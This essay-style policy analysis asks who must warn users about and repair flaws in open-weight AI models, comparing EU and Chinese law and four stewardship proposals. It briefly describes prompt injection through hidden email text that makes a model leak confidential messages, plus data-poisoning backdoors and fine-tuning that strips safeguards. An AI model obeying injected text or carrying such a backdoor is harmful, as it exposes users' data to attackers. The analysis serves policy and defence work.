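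In March a researcher finds that hidden text in an email can make the base model ignore its instructions and copy confidential messages into a reply. The firm's version has the same flaw, and criminals are already exploiting it against the firm's customers.

The Munich firm has the clearest duties. CMS considers a business to be a manufacturer if it builds an AI model, open or not, into a product and sells that product under its own name. The firm must warn the authorities within 24 hours of being reasonably sure about the attacks, tell its customers and reduce the danger without delay. It could start by requiring a person to approve every reply. If it is a small enterprise, it can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but its other duties still apply. Under a separate EU directive on defective products, it could also be liable for damage caused by a missing security update.

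The firm must also report the flaw to the Chinese developer. If it retrains the weights to remove the flaw, it must share the relevant code or documentation, though it is uncertain whether that includes the new weights. If it only adds an approval step to its own program, it may have no model repair to share.

The table sets out who would have to act on this flaw.

| Who | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act | Chinese rules |
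|---|---|---|---|
| Munich firm | Must report the attacks, protect its customers and tell the developer | Not the model's provider, and an email assistant is unlikely to be high-risk | None, unless it offers a service in China |
| Chinese developer | Unclear, because the status of weights is unclear | No specific duty to repair this flaw in a model below the systemic-risk threshold | Must report and fix it if weights count as a network product |
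| Hugging Face | None from hosting alone | Not the model's provider | None for this model |
| Volunteer who shares a compressed copy without charge | None | Not the model's provider | None outside China |

If the base model were above the systemic-risk threshold, the developer would have to assess the risk and might have to report a serious incident to the AI Office. But the developer would still depend on others to install any new weights.

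If the firm had first offered the program in 2026, it would still have to report the attacks, but it would have to repair the program only if it had substantially modified it after December 11, 2027. Under the Commission's draft guidance, every copy of a downloadable version counts as having entered the market on the day the firm first offered that version. A firm could therefore keep selling an unchanged 2026 version for years without having to repair it. CMS regards fine-tuning as a strong sign of substantial modification, so a newly trained version would probably not be exempt.

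The firm could instead offer the same assistant only as a website. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the final guidance covers software that users obtain and run themselves, but not software they only access remotely. The website's customers would have to rely on other laws, even though the firm could repair a hosted model more easily than an installed one.

None of the three regimes clearly requires anyone to find the model's other derivatives and warn their owners. The Munich firm has to tell the developer, but it doesn't have to tell a hobbyist in Spain or a company in Brazil that uses the same base model. The Chinese vulnerability rules come closest because they include a duty to inform downstream manufacturers, but the developer may not know who those manufacturers are. Anyone may voluntarily report the flaw to a European response team, which could pass the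 information on but has no register of derivatives.

The gap is wider for flaws that involve no attacker. If the Munich firm's model gave customers the wrong deadline for a tax return, the Cyber Resilience Act would not require a repair, because nobody could exploit the mistake to attack them. The AI Act would not require the developer of this smaller model to correct it either. The customers could rely on their contract with the firm, but people who had downloaded the free weights would probably have no contract promising a repair.

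## Proposals for who should look after open models

For most people who download free weights, no one is legally required to warn them about a flaw or fix it. Companies, researchers and non-profits have suggested four ways to fill this gap. Industry bodies like those that support open-source software could do this work, or everyone who makes, alters, hosts or sells a model could share it. Developers could concentrate on decisions before release, while they still have the only copy. Or users could rely on projects that publish everything needed to rebuild a model.

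The table applies these proposals to the clinic app from the first example, which runs a merged medical model. Suppose the clinic's staff notice that the app gets drug doses wrong. None of the proposals fully covers this case, so several entries are inferences from their design.

| Proposal | Who would receive the report | Who would make a fix | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared industry bodies | A foundation's response team | Member companies' engineers, mostly in the software around the model | Members, through fees and loaned staff |
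| Duties divided along the chain | The app's maker, who would pass it up the chain | Whoever introduced the fault or can block it | Each company, for its own part |
| Decisions before release | The original developer | The developer, mainly in its next model | The developer |
| Fully open projects | The project's maintainers | The maintainers, or anyone with enough computing power | Universities, governments or donors |

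### Shared industry bodies

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, and by August 4 it had more than 120 member organizations. On September 2 it moved to the Linux Foundation, which offers rival companies a neutral place to work together, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The alliance works mainly on the security of AI agents, programs that let a model use tools and take actions.

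The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues that models should be treated like software. It says that open-source programs earned people's trust because anyone could inspect them and fix their flaws, and that AI now needs the same practices, including shared tools, open standards, public review and coordinated handling of vulnerabilities.

Supporters also point to the break-in at Hugging Face. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that closed AI tools blocked the investigation because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead analyzed the attack with an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. This is good evidence that defenders need open models, but it is irrelevant to whether a foundation could repair one.

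So far the alliance's members have mostly contributed software. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists OpenShell, which limits what an agent can see and do, and Garak, which tests models for data leaks and jailbreaks. Hugging Face has offered the PyTorch Foundation its Safetensors format, which stores weights without the risk that opening the file will run hidden code. Mistral has also published a guard model, Shieldstral, and Cisco has published two small models that locate known vulnerabilities in code. These remain the companies' own models, and the alliance has announced no plan to maintain them.

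In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website listed no models that the alliance looks after. OpenSSF's work on AI has also produced tools and advice. OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group* (2026) highlights the standard for signing models, and in November the foundation announced a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI (Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources*). Neither body has publicly accepted responsibility for repairing a model's weights. Non-profits such as the Allen Institute look after models they trained themselves, but there is no well-known case of a foundation taking over maintenance of another developer's weights.

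The comparison with software is weakest when it comes to inspecting changes, because reading a change to a model's weights doesn't reveal what the change does. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, has doubts even about the alliance's software. "How do you validate that?" he asked of openly contributed code (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He thought signing code might help, but a signature on a model's weights wouldn't show how the model behaves.

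The alliance's members reply that security depends on the whole system, not only the model. An approval step like the one suggested for the Munich firm's email assistant works with any derivative, so it suits a body that can't trace them all. It helps the clinic less, because staff may not recognize a wrong dose.

The alliance's membership also limits what it can do. NVIDIA's list of partners includes Hugging Face and Mistral but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. The alliance could still publish filters and tests for Alibaba's Qwen models, but it would need Alibaba's help to retrain them on the original data.

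### Duties divided along the chain

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups, held a workshop on open models with GitHub in April 2024. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps everyone involved in making, distributing and using a model, from suppliers of data and computing power to final users. It sets out 15 ways to prevent, detect or respond to harm, and discusses which suit developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and app makers.

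One of their examples is sexual images of real people made without consent. A developer can screen the training data, and someone who adapts the model can add a filter. A hosting service can remove models built to make such images, an app maker can let users report them, and a social network can limit the images' spread. No single company could do all of this for an open model. That November, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) stated the general rule that responsibilities "should be distributed across multiple actors".

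Srikumar and colleagues also warned that in a long chain of companies, some responsibilities can end up with no one handling them. The companies differ in what they know, what they control and what they gain by acting, and poor documentation makes the problem worse.

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues built on this approach in their framework for the most capable open-weight models. Many safety plans assume that a developer can watch how people use a model and withdraw it if necessary. Tse and colleagues looked for measures that work when the developer can't do this. A developer can study how people abuse similar hosted models, test public derivatives and share early warnings with others. Companies that adapt or host models would need their own procedures for handling problems, and hosting sites could check who downloads the riskiest models.

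Z.AI, a company that releases open weights, helped write the framework and so was proposing work for others to do. But the framework also calls for a lot of work by developers before release, including testing for the worst an attacker could get from the model by fine-tuning it. It leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a released model to cause harm.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues in his dri.es essay *Responsibility follows control* that whoever controlled a choice should answer for it. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the site's owner is responsible, because the Drupal project doesn't control what people publish. But the project does control how it handles a reported vulnerability, so it has to prepare a fix and tell site owners to upgrade.

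Buytaert would make developers of open models responsible for testing them and for the decision to release them. Hosting sites would be responsible for the integrity of files and information about where they came from. Product builders would decide what data and tools the model can reach and when a person must approve its actions. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

Buytaert once wanted an agency that approved software as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. He now prefers an approach modeled on how governments regulate driving. Carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers need a license, and a bar can lose its liquor license or be held liable for serving someone visibly drunk.

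The clinic's case shows a problem with this rule. The hobbyist who merged the medical model controlled the merge, but may have no money, no test data and no further interest in the model. In that case, making the hobbyist responsible wouldn't get the model repaired. Drupal's security team, by contrast, has the source code and the skill to write a patch.

Buytaert's rule still gives the clinic some protection, because the app's maker controls whether the app uses that model. The maker can switch to another model or stop showing doses, and it can reasonably bear the cost because it earns money from the app. But somebody who runs the same merged model at home would get no warning. Srikumar and colleagues call for better communication along the chain, which takes staff. Unless a hub or foundation employs people to do this, each company can do its own part and still leave other users of the model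 unwarned.

### Deciding before release

The American AI company Thinking Machines published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that developers should widen access in steps because they can't take back a release. At each step, it says, they should choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

A developer could begin by letting a small group use the model on its servers, so that defenders can find and patch weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. The public could then get monitored access. Customers could also fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, which would give them much of the benefit of open weights and still let the developer stop misuse. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning under the name Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this step. The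 weights would become public only if the earlier steps went well.

Before release, the company tested Inkling's responses to harmful requests, including tests of text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organizations looked for other dangers, such as help with weapons, harm to vulnerable users and attempts to sabotage tasks. The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to obey harmful requests, since an attacker could do the same. On tasks related to weapons and hacking, these versions were about as capable as open models that people could already download. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

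Comparing a new model's risk with that of existing models can miss gradual increases, because every release raises the baseline. If each new model is 5% riskier than the one before, the risk after ten releases is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single increase looked serious. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the cumulative trend. They also recommend stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones, because developers can't add monitoring to an open model after release.

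Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the model's potential for misuse and let vetted security partners test it first. It then gave more people access through its own service and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability that caused alarm when Anthropic announced Mythos. He described how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. The staged release of GLM-5.3 gave defenders some time to prepare, but the published model could still find dangerous flaws.

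Developers can try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model's weights by filtering the training data. Thinking Machines thinks this could work in parts of biology, where a model learns particular procedures and results from particular documents and can't easily deduce them. A developer could leave those documents out and lose little else. In studies that Tse and colleagues cite, filtered models resisted malicious fine-tuning and did no worse on unrelated tasks. By contrast, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods for removing knowledge from a trained model.

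Someone can give a filtered model the documents that were removed from its training data and ask it to use them. A model that reasons well might also work out the missing information itself. Filtering seems less promising against hacking, since a programmer needs much the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it.

Care before release also does little to help the clinic. The dose errors may have appeared only when the hobbyist merged two models, in which case no test of the original could have found them. Supporters can reply that they are mainly concerned with dangers that no later repair could contain, and that a steward can handle ordinary faults. That is a fair answer, but it means this proposal has to be combined with one of the others.

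Buytaert would let governments block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Governments will struggle to show that blocking would reduce the danger while developers in several countries publish similar models. Voluntary delays are easier to defend because they can be short, but Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should move a model to the next stage.

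### Projects that can rebuild the model

Lin and colleagues, the University of Waterloo team behind Project Greenhouse, want to control every step of a model's training. They call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if all the data, code and computations that led to it are public and none depends on anything proprietary. A fine-tuned Qwen model can't qualify, even if its maker carefully documents the fine-tuning, because Alibaba hasn't published the earlier training steps.

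They represent training as a graph that shows which materials went into each step. A simple case has two steps:

raw text → base model

base model + training examples → finished model

Their aims are independence and reproducible research, but a steward could use the same graph to plan a repair. If someone had planted a backdoor in the training examples, the maintainers could delete the bad examples and repeat only the final step. If the poison was in the raw text, they would have to repeat both steps, at much greater cost. Either repair would produce a model that had never learned from the poisoned data, but nobody outside Alibaba can do this for Qwen's base models.

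The graph could also help a steward find other affected models. Lin and colleagues suggest that research groups publish their graphs in a common format, so that anyone could list every model trained on a given dataset. Hugging Face's `base_model` field covers only a model's parents. Tracing has to stop somewhere, and Lin and colleagues accept well-known public datasets as starting points. Other people collected and filtered the text in those datasets, so a fault from that stage could be hard to trace.

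Cost is the main obstacle. The Waterloo team kept its costs low by training small models that only rank search results. The team says it would be unreasonable to organize its research around competing with the leading labs in every area.

Training the eight-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, for example, took 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A modern graphics processor that averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 500,000 hours to repeat the work. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this would cost $1 million before any further training or testing, which is more than twice OpenSSF's average grant to a critical software project in 2025.

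Supporters can answer that few flaws require rebuilding a model from scratch and that small models are enough for many jobs. Lin and colleagues expect early systems to combine open components with a proprietary model that coordinates them. Some companies also publish more than weights. NVIDIA says its Nemotron models come with datasets and training techniques, though that may not meet the Waterloo definition.

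A university project may also lose its funding or students, leaving nobody to answer flaw reports. But another group could take over with all the same materials, which would give users more security than a single company's promise.

### Whether careless or hostile users do more harm

Srikumar and colleagues separate reckless use, by people who are misguided or uninformed, from deliberate misuse. They think product safety rules can reduce reckless use, but that misuse may also call for public defenses, such as measures against biological weapons. Supporters of industry bodies and divided duties mostly have in mind users who would accept a fix if they heard about it, while people who want to decide everything before release worry more about users who would refuse one.

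Carelessness is probably much more common than hostile use, since even harmless fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals. But the danger from hostile users doesn't depend only on how many there are. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people with no technical ability can then run.

There is little evidence so far of how much damage hostile users have done with open models. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Critical flaws such as PHP2Shell then became public in quick succession. At the end of October, Lambert largely stood by this view but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes software companies faced.

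October's events don't settle the matter. OpenAI and security companies reported the PHP flaws, so the episode shows what AI can find but not what criminals have done with open weights. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and serious harm may take longer than a few months to appear. For now, it makes sense to judge a steward by how well it serves careless and unlucky users, and release decisions by the damage a hostile user could do.

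### Whether weights without training data can be maintained

The Linux Foundation says that open models let a broad community find vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve systems over time. Lin and colleagues accept that open-weight models are useful, but they don't want to depend on weights they can't reproduce from scratch. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because only some faults require training data to address.

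Unsloth's corrected templates and the experiments with transferred patches show that outsiders can keep a model working, and often improve its behavior, using only the weights. The clinic's dose errors are the kind of fault they can address this way. If merging caused the errors, the original training data would hardly help, and a maintainer would do better to fine-tune the merged model on correct doses and test it. However, outsiders can't prove that a backdoor is gone or be sure that dangerous knowledge won't return after more fine-tuning.

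Before adopting a model, a foundation could reduce this risk by asking the developer to put its training data and code in escrow. Some software customers already use escrow, in which a supplier deposits its source code with a third party that releases it if the supplier goes out of business. Copyright and privacy law might prevent the developer from depositing some of the data, and the foundation would still need money to rebuild the model.

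### Whether rivals will pay for a model they don't own

Competing companies already fund shared software. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave a total of $12.5 million for open-source security, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), and several of them later lent engineers to Akrites. These companies all depend on the same libraries, and none sells OpenSSL as a product. In contrast, companies can choose among many AI models, and some potential funders sell models that compete with the open ones.

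A hypothetical example shows why this choice matters. Suppose maintaining one model costs $600,000 a year, and ten companies would each save $150,000 if somebody did it. If all ten use the same model, each pays $60,000 and comes out $90,000 ahead. If instead four use one model, three use a second and three use a third, the four would each pay $150,000 and only break even, while the other six would each pay $200,000 to save $150,000. No company would then have a reason to pay, even though all ten would need maintenance as much as before.

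Developers of closed models have even less reason to contribute, since a well-maintained free model could take their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic helped fund the software grants and establish Akrites, but neither belonged to the Open Secure AI Alliance in September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. They may have stayed out for reasons other than competition.

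NVIDIA has more to gain, because it sells chips to people who run almost any model. Cloud companies charge for use of the open models they host, and firms with a product built around one model might pay for its upkeep, as sponsors do for Debian's long-term support. These companies are most likely to pay for an old model that many of them still use but its developer no longer wants to maintain. For less popular models, a foundation could probably raise money only for shared work, such as common tests, warnings and the software that runs the models.
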